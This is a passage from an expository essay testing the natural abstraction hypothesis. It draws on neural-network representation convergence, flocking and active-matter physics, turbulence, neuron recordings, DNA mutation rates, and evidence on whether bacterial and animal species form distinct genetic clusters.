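He began with randomly connected networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus normally distributed noise. There, two groups of variables with zero covariance are independent, so covariances capture all the information one region contains about another. Between two distant regions of 110 variables each, the covariance had about three to ten significant dimensions, depending on how one counts. When he compared the first region with a different distant one, two of the three main dimensions stayed the same. This fits the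 claim that little information survives over distance, but it can't show whether that information matches human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

More realistic systems were much harder, because the local linear approximations he planned to use fail in chaotic systems.

Doubling a number between 0 and 1 twenty times multiplies it by about a million, so measuring the result to the nearest whole number gives the original to about one part in a million. A second rule also drops the whole-number part after each doubling, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Both rules double small differences at almost every point, so their local linear approximations stretch errors in the same way. But if all starting numbers are equally likely, the second rule's result gives no information about whether the original was above or below one half. That information is lost because numbers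 that pass 1 wrap around to 0, which you can't see by examining a small region.

After six months, Wentworth had the Telephone Theorem but had not run the planned experiments on realistic systems. The best tests of convergence have come from people who compared existing networks, usually for other reasons.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), Xinghong Fu, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained many copies of a network on standard mechanics problems, each from a different random start, and compared the theories the copies learned. The theories became more alike as the training included more kinds of physical system, though they sometimes fell into distinct groups. With simple systems, the networks tended to learn a Hamiltonian theory, which uses momentum, and with more complex ones a Lagrangian theory, which uses velocity. Physicists can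 translate between the two for ordinary mechanical systems, so networks that use different coordinates can still describe the same physics. But Fu, Liu and Tegmark had designed the networks around these two kinds of theory, which greatly limited how the learned theories could differ.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), by Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues, compares nearly sixty scientific models with much more varied designs. Some represent a molecule as a string of characters, others as a graph or as atoms in three dimensions, and others deal with proteins. The paper reports that the models' internal representations were strongly aligned, and that models of the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. This held for structures similar to the training data. On very different structures, nearly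 all the models produced representations that carried little information, and these were alike only because they had all lost the same distinctions.

The broadest claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they checked whether items that are close together in a vision model are also close together in a language model. More capable language models matched the vision models better, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

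In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise with the networks' size, even without any real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models of images and text still tended to agree about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Such agreement is weaker than sharing variables, because two models could agree on every item's nearest neighbours and still differ in overall structure.

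### A shared world or shared data

Similarities in data and training could also explain why vision and language models converge, without any appeal to natural abstractions. The photographs and text they train on are both products of human culture. People decide what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras that record roughly the wavelengths people can see. Nearly all of this material concerns objects of human size. The networks also have similar designs and training methods, which tend to favour simple, smooth solutions. If physics doesn't favour any particular summary, a network trained only on quantum simulations or data about the large-scale structure of the universe might form quite different concepts.

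A defender can reply that a network trained on all these sources together would converge on one description. But the data would still come from instruments that people designed to measure things their theories had led them to look for.

Shared human data can't easily explain the magnet experiments, since the snapshots come from a simple rule about neighbouring spins. Shared training methods are harder to rule out. *Invariance before structure* describes an experiment in which networks with 100 different settings learned to predict chaotic systems. The researchers scored whether a network's settings could be inferred from how well its representation tracked the true state, with 1 meaning they could not. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training. When the researchers scrambled the targets, so that there was no sequence to learn, it still rose to about 0.85. About two-fifths of the increase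 therefore occurred without the networks learning how the systems change over time, although they still received the real inputs.

Greenspan and colleagues expect the coarse-grainings inside a network to reflect its architecture, data and training, and they don't expect a single correct way to describe them. If they are right, some physical variables could still turn up in nearly every network, but agreement between similar networks would be poor evidence for such variables.

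Changing the sensors would be a better test. One network could learn from video of a double pendulum and another from the changing forces on its pivot. If the learned variables reflect the pendulum, you should be able to work out either network's variables from the other's, to within the precision of the sensors. If they mostly reflect the form of the data, this should become less accurate as the sensors become less alike. The same comparison on scrambled recordings would show how much agreement comes from the training method alone.

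Changes of scale are harder to interpret, because the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts different summaries at different distances. A network trained on molecular collisions and another trained on weather maps should learn different summaries whichever explanation is right. Comparisons are more useful where physics predicts the same summary over a wide range of distances. In a cold magnet, for example, networks trained to predict spins 50 and 500 sites away should both learn the direction of magnetisation.

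Comparisons of architectures need to keep the task fixed, since Koch-Janusz and Ringel got different variables by changing only the objective. Such comparisons would be most informative in simulated worlds like Wentworth's random networks, for which people have no existing concepts. A researcher could build in a conserved quantity that has no counterpart in physics and train networks of very different designs to make long-range predictions. If all the networks recovered that quantity, human photographs and language could not explain the agreement.

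## Driven and living systems

A gas in a sealed box and a magnet at a fixed temperature settle into equilibrium, but a river, a flame or a bacterium never does, because energy keeps flowing through it. Physicists call such systems driven, and a theory of natural abstractions that left them out would not cover most of what people talk about.

At equilibrium, the probability of a configuration depends only on its energy and the temperature. To predict a magnet's magnetisation, you can therefore work out the free energy (the energy minus the temperature times the entropy) for each possible magnetisation. The magnet will settle at the magnetisation with the lowest free energy.

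Driven systems have no such general recipe. Imagine a molecule with three shapes, A, B and C, of equal energy. At equilibrium, it spends a third of its time in each, however fast it switches between them. Now suppose a chemical fuel drives it from A to B to C and back to A, and that it stays an average of one second in A, half a second in B and a quarter of a second in C. It then spends 4/7 of its time in A, 2/7 in B and 1/7 in C. The energies haven't changed, but you now need the speed of every step to work out the probabilities. You also need a new macrovariable, the net number of cycles per second, which is zero at equilibrium.

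A driven system can also keep a record of its past for as long as its energy supply lasts. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner grew genetically identical *E. coli* in the same weak solution of a chemical that switches on the genes for digesting lactose. Bacteria that had earlier been in a strong solution kept the genes on, as did their descendants for many generations, while the others kept them off. One of these genes codes for a pump that brings in more of the chemical, so the "on" state sustains itself. Each cell division halves the number of pumps per cell, and the record survives only because the cells keep using energy to make more. To predict what such a cell will do, you need to know this one bit of its history as well as its genes and surroundings.

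### Air in motion

Flowing fluids show that a driven system can still have a short summary. A fan does work on the air in a room, and friction within the air turns that work into heat. Engineers nevertheless predict the flow from five numbers at each point: the densities of mass and energy, and the three components of momentum.

Collisions conserve mass, energy and the three components of momentum, so a patch of air can lose momentum only by passing it to neighbouring patches, which takes about 0.07 seconds over a millimetre. Everything else about the molecules changes in less than a nanosecond. Each small patch is therefore very close to equilibrium, even though the room as a whole is not. This description fails inside a strong shock wave, where the density jumps within a few times the distance a molecule travels between collisions.

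### Flocks

Birds in a flock don't conserve momentum, because they push against the air. In *Flocks, herds, and schools*, Toner and Tu nevertheless found a description of flocks that resembles the one for fluids. They had in mind simulations in which each bird tries to match the direction of its near neighbours but makes random errors. They averaged over regions somewhat larger than the spacing between birds, which left only the density of birds and their average velocity at each point.

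Density changes slowly because the number of birds is constant, while the direction of flight changes slowly because the rules favour no direction. Nothing pushes a flock that has turned as a whole back to its old course. If only part of the flock turns, its neighbours pull it back, but this takes longer the larger the part is. The rules do favour a particular speed, so speed quickly returns to its usual value. Chen, Jentsch and colleagues (2025), in *The inconvenient truth about flocks*, emphasise that the equations for flocks come from symmetry alone and that the direction obeys no conservation law. The direction of magnetisation in a cold magnet also persists without a conservation law.

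In one respect, a flock can be summarised better than the corresponding system at equilibrium, because its members can share a common direction over any distance. In a flat magnet whose atoms can point any way within the plane, small misalignments between neighbours add up, so distant atoms have no common direction at any temperature above absolute zero. Toner and Tu concluded that a flock moving in a plane can have one, however large it is. Birds that stray from the common direction also move relative to the others and meet new neighbours. This spreads information through the flock faster than passing it from bird to bird, which helps to correct the misalignment.

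The details have proved harder. Three exponents describe a flock at large scales. One, χ, gives the change in directional fluctuations with distance across the flock, another, ζ, compares distances along and across the direction of flight, and the third, z, relates distance to time. Toner and Tu gave what they believed were exact values for two dimensions, including χ = −1/5. Chen and colleagues, who include Toner, now reject these values. For flocks in which births and deaths hold the density constant, they derive two equations,

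χ = ζ − 1 and z = 1 + ζ + 2χ,

and argue that no third exact equation is possible. For flocks with a fixed number of birds, they find none at all.

Chaté and Solon (2026), in *Emergent Symmetry in Constant-Density Flocks*, claim to have found the third equation, χ + z = 1. With the other two, it gives χ = −1/4, ζ = 3/4 and z = 5/4. It follows from a symmetry that the flock's small-scale equations generally lack but acquire under renormalization. They showed this only in a first approximation, but their simulations agree with the exponents. The practical difference between the old and new values is modest. When the distance increases 10,000 times, directional fluctuations shrink by a factor of about 6 with the old value of χ, −1/5, and by a factor of 10 with the new one.

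Both sides of this dispute describe the flock by its direction and disagree only about how that direction fluctuates. The common direction may not last, which is a more serious limit on this description. Chaté and Solon acknowledge that in earlier simulations of constant-density flocks, the order always broke up eventually, though it could persist over long times and distances.

### A pressure that depends on the wall

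Pressure is a basic quantity for describing a gas, and at equilibrium it doesn't depend on what the container is made of. Solon, Fily and colleagues (2014), in *Pressure is not a state function for generic active fluids*, showed that it usually does in active fluids, whose particles propel themselves. Examples include crawling bacteria and tiny plastic beads that roll across a surface.

A self-propelled particle that runs into a wall keeps pushing until it turns away. If the particle is round, the wall doesn't affect how it turns. But a wall twists an elongated particle until it lies parallel to the surface, where it no longer pushes. A stiffer wall twists it faster, so the fluid exerts less pressure on a stiff wall than on a soft one. For elliptical particles that don't interact with one another, Solon and colleagues obtained approximately

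P = P₀ (1 − e^(−s))/s,

where P₀ is the pressure of round particles with the same speed and density. The number s increases with the stiffness of the wall and the elongation of the particles, and decreases if the particles change direction quickly at random.

| Value of s | Pressure as a share of P₀ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

They tested this by simulating 10,000 particles in a box with a movable partition in the middle. One face of the partition was four times as stiff as the other. With round particles that didn't interact, the partition stayed where it was. With elliptical ones, it moved towards the side with the stiff face, compressing the fluid there until the two pressures matched. No gas at equilibrium could move the partition this way, whatever the shape of its molecules. For the simulated values of s, 1 and 4, the formula implies the partition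 should stop about 70% of the way across the box.

Pressures can also differ within a fluid that has no net flow. Some artificial particles swim faster in brighter light. If they swim twice as fast in one half of a box, they end up half as dense there. The pressure in that half is still twice as high, because it depends on the square of the speed. The surface the particles move on absorbs the difference in force.

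The pressure of round particles depends only on the fluid if the particles don't twist one another and their speed doesn't depend on how crowded they are. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pressure in active matter*, review a decade of such cases and conclude that the relation between pressure and density is fragile. Solon and colleagues know of no experimental system that meets these conditions exactly. They leave open what happens when the surrounding liquid conserves momentum, as it does around swimming bacteria.

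Distant parts of an active fluid can still share a short summary. In the simplest case, the pressure on a given wall is proportional to the density of the particles, so two observers with different gauges could both work out the density if they knew how their own gauges behaved. But if they assumed that the variables of equilibrium physics carry over, they would choose pressure as the summary and disagree about its value, even though both had measured correctly.

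### Eddies of every size

Turbulence poses a different difficulty. Wind near the ground contains eddies from about a millimetre to about a kilometre across. The largest get their energy from the wind and break up into smaller ones, which break up again, until friction converts the motion of the smallest into heat. According to Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3. If a kilometre-wide eddy takes 1,000 seconds, one a metre wide takes ten seconds and one a millimetre wide takes a tenth of a second.

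Over that whole range, no gap separates slow, large motions from fast, small ones. A forecaster who averages the wind over ten-metre boxes discards eddies five metres across, which last 63% as long as the smallest ones she keeps and constantly alter their motion. She therefore can't predict the averaged wind from its present values alone. Engineers compensate with formulas for the average effect of the missing eddies. They fit these formulas partly to experiments, and a different box size needs different corrections.

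The difficulty in describing turbulence lies entirely at scales between a millimetre and a kilometre. The smallest eddies are about 15,000 times wider than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, so the five numbers at each point work as well as they do in smooth flow. The average behaviour of turbulence also has a short description. In Kolmogorov's theory, the typical difference in velocity between two points depends only on their separation and the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. Measurements come close to this, although violent gusts are more common than the theory predicts. Like the molecule's cycles per second, this rate is zero at equilibrium, so it would not be on a list of equilibrium variables.

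### One DNA molecule

Moving one molecule of air by a nanometre soon changes the paths of its neighbours, but no pressure gauge will show it. Living things can amplify a change that small until it is visible. Nearly all cases of achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, result from a change to one letter of one gene. About four in five people with the condition have parents of average height. In those cases, the change arose in one DNA molecule, usually in a sperm cell, and the growing body copied it into trillions of cells.

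DNA challenges the idea that microscopic detail averages out at larger scales. Two DNA molecules with the same letters in a different order have nearly the same mass and energy, so a physicist who kept only the usual macrovariables would discard the order, which is what matters most biologically. Many changes to the letters have no visible effect, but which ones matter depends on the cellular machinery that reads the DNA, so you can't tell from the molecule alone.

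A defender of the argument from physics can reply that the order of the letters lasts because cells copy it accurately. For the Telephone Theorem, nearly perfect copying with error correction can serve the same purpose as a conservation law, and copying in *E. coli* is nearly perfect. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* used 19 genomes from an experiment that had run for 40,000 generations, and counted changes that don't alter any protein, which natural selection mostly doesn't affect. The resulting rate was 8.9 × 10^-11 changes per letter per generation. At that rate, a given letter would be unchanged in 99.99% of lineages after a million generations.

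The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so this rate means one new change in about 2,400 genomes per generation. Heewook Lee and colleagues let separate lines of bacteria accumulate mutations, then sequenced them, and in 2012 reported a rate of about one in 1,000. In *Contrasting Mutation Rates from Specific-Locus and Long-Term Mutation-Accumulation Procedures* (2012), Drake discusses why such methods can give different rates. Either rate is low enough for the defender's argument.

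Much of this accuracy comes from repair. In *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Dettman, Sztepanacz and Kassen (2016) found that bacteria mutated more than a hundred times as fast without the repair system that fixes mismatched letters after copying. Accuracy also depends on a flow of energy, the same thing that makes equilibrium variables unreliable in an active fluid. At equilibrium, a cell's ability to tell right letters from wrong ones would be limited by the difference in how tightly they bind. In 1974 John Hopfield showed that a cell can exceed this limit by using energy to check each letter more than once. If one check lets through one wrong letter in a hundred, two independent checks let through one in ten thousand.

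With this reply, one can still claim that some information survives almost perfectly, but not that there is little of it. At two bits per letter, one *E. coli* cell shares about nine million bits with its distant descendants, far more than a novel contains. Unlike the conservation of energy, this copying also requires upkeep, since a cell's DNA starts to decay when the cell dies.

### A thousand neurons

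Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, tried to apply renormalization directly to a living system. They recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, while a mouse ran along a virtual track. Averaging over nearby cells, as one would in a magnet, made little sense because neurons connect across distances as wide as the whole recorded area. So they used correlation in place of distance:

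1. Find the two cells whose activity is most strongly correlated and add their signals together.
2. Do the same with the remaining cells until every cell has a partner.
3. Treat each pair as a single cell and repeat, to get clusters of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

If neurons were independent, the probability that a whole cluster is silent would fall exponentially with its size, K. In the recordings, it fell exponentially with K^0.87, so a cluster of 256 neurons was silent about as often as 125 independent ones would be. The time over which a cluster's activity stayed correlated grew as K^0.11, so it slightly less than doubled from single cells to clusters of 256. As clusters grew, the distribution of activity approached a fixed shape, which was not the bell curve expected from adding up weakly related signals. Two more mice gave the same exponents within the margin of error, although no two mice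 have the same neurons. Meshulam and colleagues took these results as a sign that the network has simple large-scale behaviour of its own, like a magnet near its critical point.

Others have found simpler explanations. The model in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (2020) reproduces the results to within experimental error with neurons that don't interact but respond to the same hidden, changing influences. In *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* (2025), Briguglio, Lee and colleagues identify the animal's position as a likely influence. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in particular spots. Meshulam and colleagues had simulated independent place cells and found no such scaling. But Briguglio and colleagues used a 40-metre virtual track, on which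 the cells differed greatly in how many spots they responded to. When they included this variety in a simulation of independent cells, the exponents matched those of their own four mice.

Their explanation is easiest to follow if every cell responds to a single one-metre stretch of track. With 1,000 cells, about 25 are active at any point. Clusters of fewer than 25 cells contain cells with overlapping stretches, so merging them mainly strengthens the response. Merging larger clusters only lengthens the stretch. A graph of activity against cluster size therefore bends at about 25. If the stretches vary in length, the bend comes at a different size for each cell, and the average looks like the straight line that physicists associate with a critical point.

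Briguglio and colleagues also found that the measured exponents changed when they used fewer neurons or a shorter section of track, which shouldn't happen in a system that looks the same at every scale. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation for place cells, though it doesn't rule out critical behaviour elsewhere in the brain. *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025) calls it unclear whether such scaling appears only near a critical point. Researchers still use the method, and *Early psychosis shows deviations in scaling behaviour within a critical regime* (2026) applies it to patients.

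If Briguglio and colleagues are right, the recordings still contain a good candidate for a natural latent, the mouse's position. In their model, the cells are independent once you know where the mouse is, which is mediation. With enough cells, you could also estimate the position from either half of them, which is approximate redundancy. The mouse's position is a much simpler summary than a new law of neural activity, and it describes the mouse's surroundings as much as its brain.

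### Summaries that animals make for themselves

In all the cases so far, a scientist does the coarse-graining. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack (2017) proposes that living systems also do it, and that biologists should look for the summaries an organism or group actually uses.

Flack's main example is power in a group of macaques. Two monkeys fight repeatedly, and when one concludes that it will usually lose, it starts signaling submission to the other at peaceful moments. The signal reduces a long history of fights to a single fact about which monkey is stronger. Each monkey also seems to keep rough track of who signals to it and how often, which shows how far the group agrees that this monkey can win fights. Flack calls this agreement the monkey's power. Fights happen many times an hour, but power changes much more slowly, so it is a better guide than individual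 fights to how much a monkey stands to lose in a future encounter. A few very powerful monkeys can break up other monkeys' fights without anyone challenging them.

Flack describes this as downward causation, in which a property of the whole group affects its members. The phrase is controversial. *How causal is “circular causality”?* distinguishes downward causation from ordinary cases, such as a stone breaking a window, because the whole is supposed to act on its own parts. In Flack's modest version, individual monkeys still do all the causing, by responding to their own estimates of power. She speaks of a new level of organisation only when the property is stable and predicts the group's future, and when nearly all the members use it and largely agree about it.

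This gives biologists a way to choose between summaries that doesn't depend on their own interests. If macaques behave differently according to power, a scientist who leaves it out will predict their behaviour less well, whatever she hoped to study. But the summary need not be accurate. Flack expects animals to make errors that a physicist's averages would not contain, because they have limited memories and each sees only some of the fights. She suggests measuring how much of a group property reflects underlying facts, such as fighting ability, and how much comes from the way the members combine their opinions. Power reflects fighting ability only loosely. Because power changes slowly, monkeys can keep deferring to an animal that has grown weak, and its power then persists largely because they still act on it. The energy of a gas, by contrast, doesn't depend on anything inside or outside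 the gas keeping track of it.

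## Species, organisms and genes

Biologists describe living things in terms of species, organisms and genes. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for living systems, these categories should be among its best examples. We can test each by asking whether there are gaps between clusters, whether many separate parts of a thing reveal which cluster it belongs to, and whether investigators with different purposes draw the same boundaries.

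### Why species should form clusters

Relatives resemble one another in thousands of ways because they inherit nearly exact copies of the same DNA. But descent alone produces a family tree, which can have relatives at every distance, with no gap between second and third cousins.

Interbreeding can create gaps between populations, because a new variant of a gene can spread throughout an interbreeding population but not to a population that no longer mates with it. Differences therefore build up between such populations while staying small within each one. In 1942 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another but not with other groups.

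Interbreeding also makes a species approximately a natural latent. If two genes are on different chromosomes, random mating halves any statistical association between them in each generation, so only about a thousandth of it remains after ten generations. Once you know that an animal is a tiger, knowing one of its genes therefore does little to help you predict another, although either gene could help you recognise a tiger. The genes are only approximately independent because tigers mate with their neighbours. You could probably infer a tiger's home region as well as its species from half of its genome, and the region would help you predict the other half.

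Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but most also take in DNA from other bacteria and use it to replace the matching stretch of their own. In *Genomic divergence across the tree of life*, Hart, Moran and Ochman (2025) explain why this should sharpen the boundaries between species. The replacement works only if the new DNA closely resembles the old. As two lineages diverge, they exchange less DNA, which lets them diverge faster.

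Animals and plants can stop interbreeding after far smaller changes. Suppose a population splits in two, and one gene changes in the first half and a different gene in the second. Each new variant works well with the genes around it, but the two have never been in the same body. A hybrid that inherits both may die or be sterile, even if the rest of the DNA is almost identical in the two halves.

### Eight billion comparisons

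The largest test of these ideas used bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. In *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018) compared about 90,000 genomes and calculated the average nucleotide identity for each pair, which is the percentage of DNA letters that match in the genes the two share. Of 8 billion comparisons, 680 million gave an identity of 76% or more, and only 17 million of those fell between 83% and 95%.

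A cutoff at 95% also matched the existing names. Among pairs with the same species name, 98.5% were above it, and 93.1% of the pairs above it had the same name. Most of the exceptions paired *E. coli* with *Shigella*. *Shigella* belongs within *E. coli* by its genome, but it has kept a separate name because it causes dysentery.

Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) replied in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* that a continuum could produce the same result. They simulated 3,000 genomes on a family tree that branched at a constant rate and contained no species. Only 0.11% of the comparisons fell between 83% and 95% identity, compared with 0.21% in the real data. Almost all pairs in a large family tree are distant relatives, so few are moderately close.

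The near-empty gap is therefore weak evidence for species. Murray and colleagues attribute the peak above 95% to microbiologists repeatedly sequencing the same few kinds. The database had more than 5,000 *E. coli* genomes. Jain and colleagues compared each pair in both directions, so *E. coli* alone accounts for some 25 million comparisons, more than fall in the whole gap. When Murray and colleagues tested the 95% rule on 3,000 genomes chosen for their diversity, comparing each with its closest match, the two success rates fell to 73.4% and 83.3%.

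In a published reply, Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) objected that picking the most dissimilar members of each species makes clusters disappear. They put more weight on DNA taken directly from seawater, soil or the gut, without growing the organisms in a laboratory. Random fragments from such a sample represent organisms in proportion to their numbers. When researchers match the fragments to a reference genome, they usually find many above 95% identity, many below 85%, and few in between. Rodriguez-R and colleagues also denied that 95% is a fixed limit. For some marine groups the boundary is at 90–92%, while anthrax bacteria are all more than 99% alike.

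The two sides are partly counting different things. Murray and colleagues want each lineage to count equally, while the reply counts cells in a particular place. The difference matters for the Thaumarchaeota, a group of marine archaea that form a tight cluster at any one depth. If you take one genome from each depth, the identities range from about 89% to nearly 100%, without an obvious break. Rodriguez-R and colleagues argue that abundance should count because each population does well only at its own depth, so the populations can't replace one another. That is a good reason for an ecologist to count cells, but someone reconstructing the family tree could reasonably count lineages.

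Later work has mostly supported the existence of clusters. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* found that gaps between species persisted even when fragments came from lakes on different continents. Before the dispute, Olm, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*, had found discrete groups in both genome databases and environmental surveys, and identified gene exchange as a likely cause.

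In *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness* (2024), Conrad, Brink and colleagues tried to measure whether exchange is frequent enough to hold a species together. Suppose two genomes of four million letters differ at 3% of positions and have recently swapped matching stretches totalling 600,000 letters. The swaps erased about 18,000 differences. If the swapped stretches have since acquired new differences at 0.1% of their letters, mutation has added about 4,000 across the whole genome in the same time. Exchange is then removing differences 4.5 times as fast as mutation adds them. In *Salinibacter ruber*, a bacterium that lives in salt ponds, the ratio was often between 3 and 5. Genomes in the same cluster also rose and fell in abundance together, which suggests that they share a way of life. Konstantinos Konstantinidis was an author of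 this study, the original paper and the reply, so this study is not independent support, but Olm's and Hart's groups are separate.

### Which gap marks a species?

*An ANI gap within bacterial species* reports another gap, at around 99.5% identity. Among 330 named species, 235,527 pairs of genomes had identities between 99.2% and 99.8%, whereas an even spread would have produced about 642,000. Bacteria therefore form clusters within clusters, and a microbiologist has to decide which level to call a species.

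The level of identity at which barriers to gene exchange appear also varies between groups, from 90% to 98% according to *Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage*. Hart and colleagues note that about 30% of well-sampled bacterial species, defined by gene exchange, include members less than 95% alike.

Animal and plant species are much more uniform than bacterial ones. Hart and colleagues compared protein-coding genes within each of 762 species of animals, plants, fungi and protozoa. In 633 of these species, even the least similar members they found were at least 99% identical. The least similar humans were 99.6% identical. Humans and chimpanzees were 99.1% identical, so the bacterial cutoff would put both in one species. Of 173 pairs of closely related species, 23 had almost no gap between them.

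You can usually identify an animal's species from many separate parts of its genome, provided that each part is long enough. A thousand letters of coding DNA would differ at about nine places between a human and a chimpanzee and at up to four between two humans, which is close enough for chance to mislead you. With 100,000 letters, the numbers would be about 900 and up to 400. In bacteria, where you draw the line between two lineages can depend on which genes you read. Hart and colleagues point out that lineages can go on exchanging their most similar regions, such as the genes for ribosomal RNA, long after they have stopped exchanging the rest.

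### Plants, ring species and local names

Botanists have often doubted that plant species are real, because so many plants hybridise or reproduce without sex. Loren Rieseberg, Troy Wood and Eric Baack tested this in *The nature of plant species* (2006), using studies of more than 400 genera of plants and animals. Over 80% of the genera contained distinct clusters of physically similar organisms, but fewer than 60% of the named species matched a cluster, and the match was no worse in plants than in animals. In crossing experiments, about 70% of plant species were reproductively independent of their relatives. The mismatches came from asexual reproduction, changes in chromosome number and taxonomists dividing plants too finely, not from present-day hybrids.

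But interbreeding is a matter of degree. *Eco-Geography and Phenology Are the Major Drivers of Reproductive Isolation* measured reproductive isolation between species of royal iris, on a scale where 1 is complete isolation. Pairs ranged from 0.078 to 0.99, though most were near the top. Among cyanobacteria of the genus *Microcoleus*, *Population and herbarium genomics provide a comprehensive framework* reports that genetic exchange within a species affected between 15% and 53% of the genome, and exchange with outsiders between 1.5% and 29%. Every species exchanged more within itself than with outsiders, but the two ranges overlap, so no single level of exchange would separate all the species.

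In a ring species, reproductive isolation varies with distance. Greenish warblers live in the forests around the Tibetan Plateau, and their songs and plumage change gradually from one population to the next. In Siberia, where the two ends of the ring meet, the birds seldom interbreed. Neighbouring populations seem to belong to one species, but those at the ends look like separate species. In 2014 Miguel Alcaide, Darren Irwin and colleagues found signs in the birds' genomes that gene flow had previously broken down at more than one place around the ring. The gradual change may therefore result partly from populations that separated and met again.

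Mayr had evidence of another kind from the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea, where he collected birds in 1928. By his account, he distinguished 137 species and the local people had 136 names for them, with one name covering two similar warblers. The agreement is impressive because the local people had not learned their categories from European zoologists. But they and Mayr were all human, and they all recognised birds mainly by sight and sound, as many birds recognise their mates.

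Agreement is weaker for other groups and at other levels. Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam, also of New Guinea, do not class the cassowary as a bird. In 1966 Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names used by Tzeltal speakers in Mexico with botanical species and found that only about a third matched one to one. Many names covered several species, and others divided a single species, often an important crop.

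Better instruments can also reveal divisions in nature that no one had recognized. Until the 1990s, zoologists treated Britain's most common bat as one species. Recordings then showed that some of these bats call at around 45 kilohertz and others at around 55, both far above human hearing, and genetic tests confirmed that there were two species. The two species had been separate all along, and zoologists discovered this with a new instrument, without changing their purpose in classifying bats. This fits Wentworth's expectation that observers converge as they extend their senses.

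### What counts as one organism?

A tiger is plainly one organism, but biologists can count some other living things in several ways. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks that grew from one root system and share one genome. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. A siphonophore, such as the Portuguese man o' war, grows from one fertilised egg into a colony of specialised units. Some catch food, some digest it and some reproduce, and each corresponds anatomically to a whole animal in related species.

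| | By genetic origin | By what survives as a unit | By anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen grove | One | Thousands of trunks, or one root system | Thousands of trees |
| Lichen | Two or more | Usually one | One body |
| Siphonophore | One | One | Many animals |

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for a definition that doesn't depend on genes, membranes or reproduction. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. To apply this, you first divide everything you have measured into a system, with state Sₙ at step n, and its environment, with state Eₙ. You then calculate three quantities:

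- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), the information the system's present state gives about its next one. They call this organismal individuality.
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), the information the system adds if you already know the environment, which they call colonial individuality.
- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), the information the environment adds if you already know the system. This measures how far the environment determines what happens.

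Simple systems with two equally likely states show how these differ.

| Next state of the system | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its present state | Random at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | Random at each step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the environment | Never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows whether system and environment match | Random at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 |

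The third row is awkward for the definition. A stone in a cave takes on the cave's temperature, and if that never changes, the stone's present temperature perfectly predicts its future temperature. The stone therefore scores as well on the first measure as a system that maintains its own state. It scores zero on the second, so the choice of measure depends on which kind of individuality you are looking for.

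A more serious problem is deciding where the individual ends. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither A* nor A can fall when you move part of the environment into the system, so the largest system always gets the highest score. For example, two unrelated stones that each preserve one bit score two bits together. Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for size but don't choose one. A fixed penalty per variable wouldn't be enough, because if each stone's score exceeds its penalty, so does the pair's.

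*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter version of the idea to simulated ecosystems. A set of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. These conditions give the individual a boundary, but raw mutual information can't decrease when variables are added, so the boundary must come from how predictions are scored.

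The length of a time step matters too. An aspen trunk might live for a century and its root system for many thousands of years. Each trunk helps to predict its own future if you measure the grove once a year, but only the root system does if you measure once every thousand years. Individuality can also appear or disappear when the time step is fixed. *Community First Theory* describes colonies of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled animal, in which 97% of cells were at first strongly coupled to their siblings. By the time a colony had eight cells, siblings added almost nothing to predictions about 27% of the cells.

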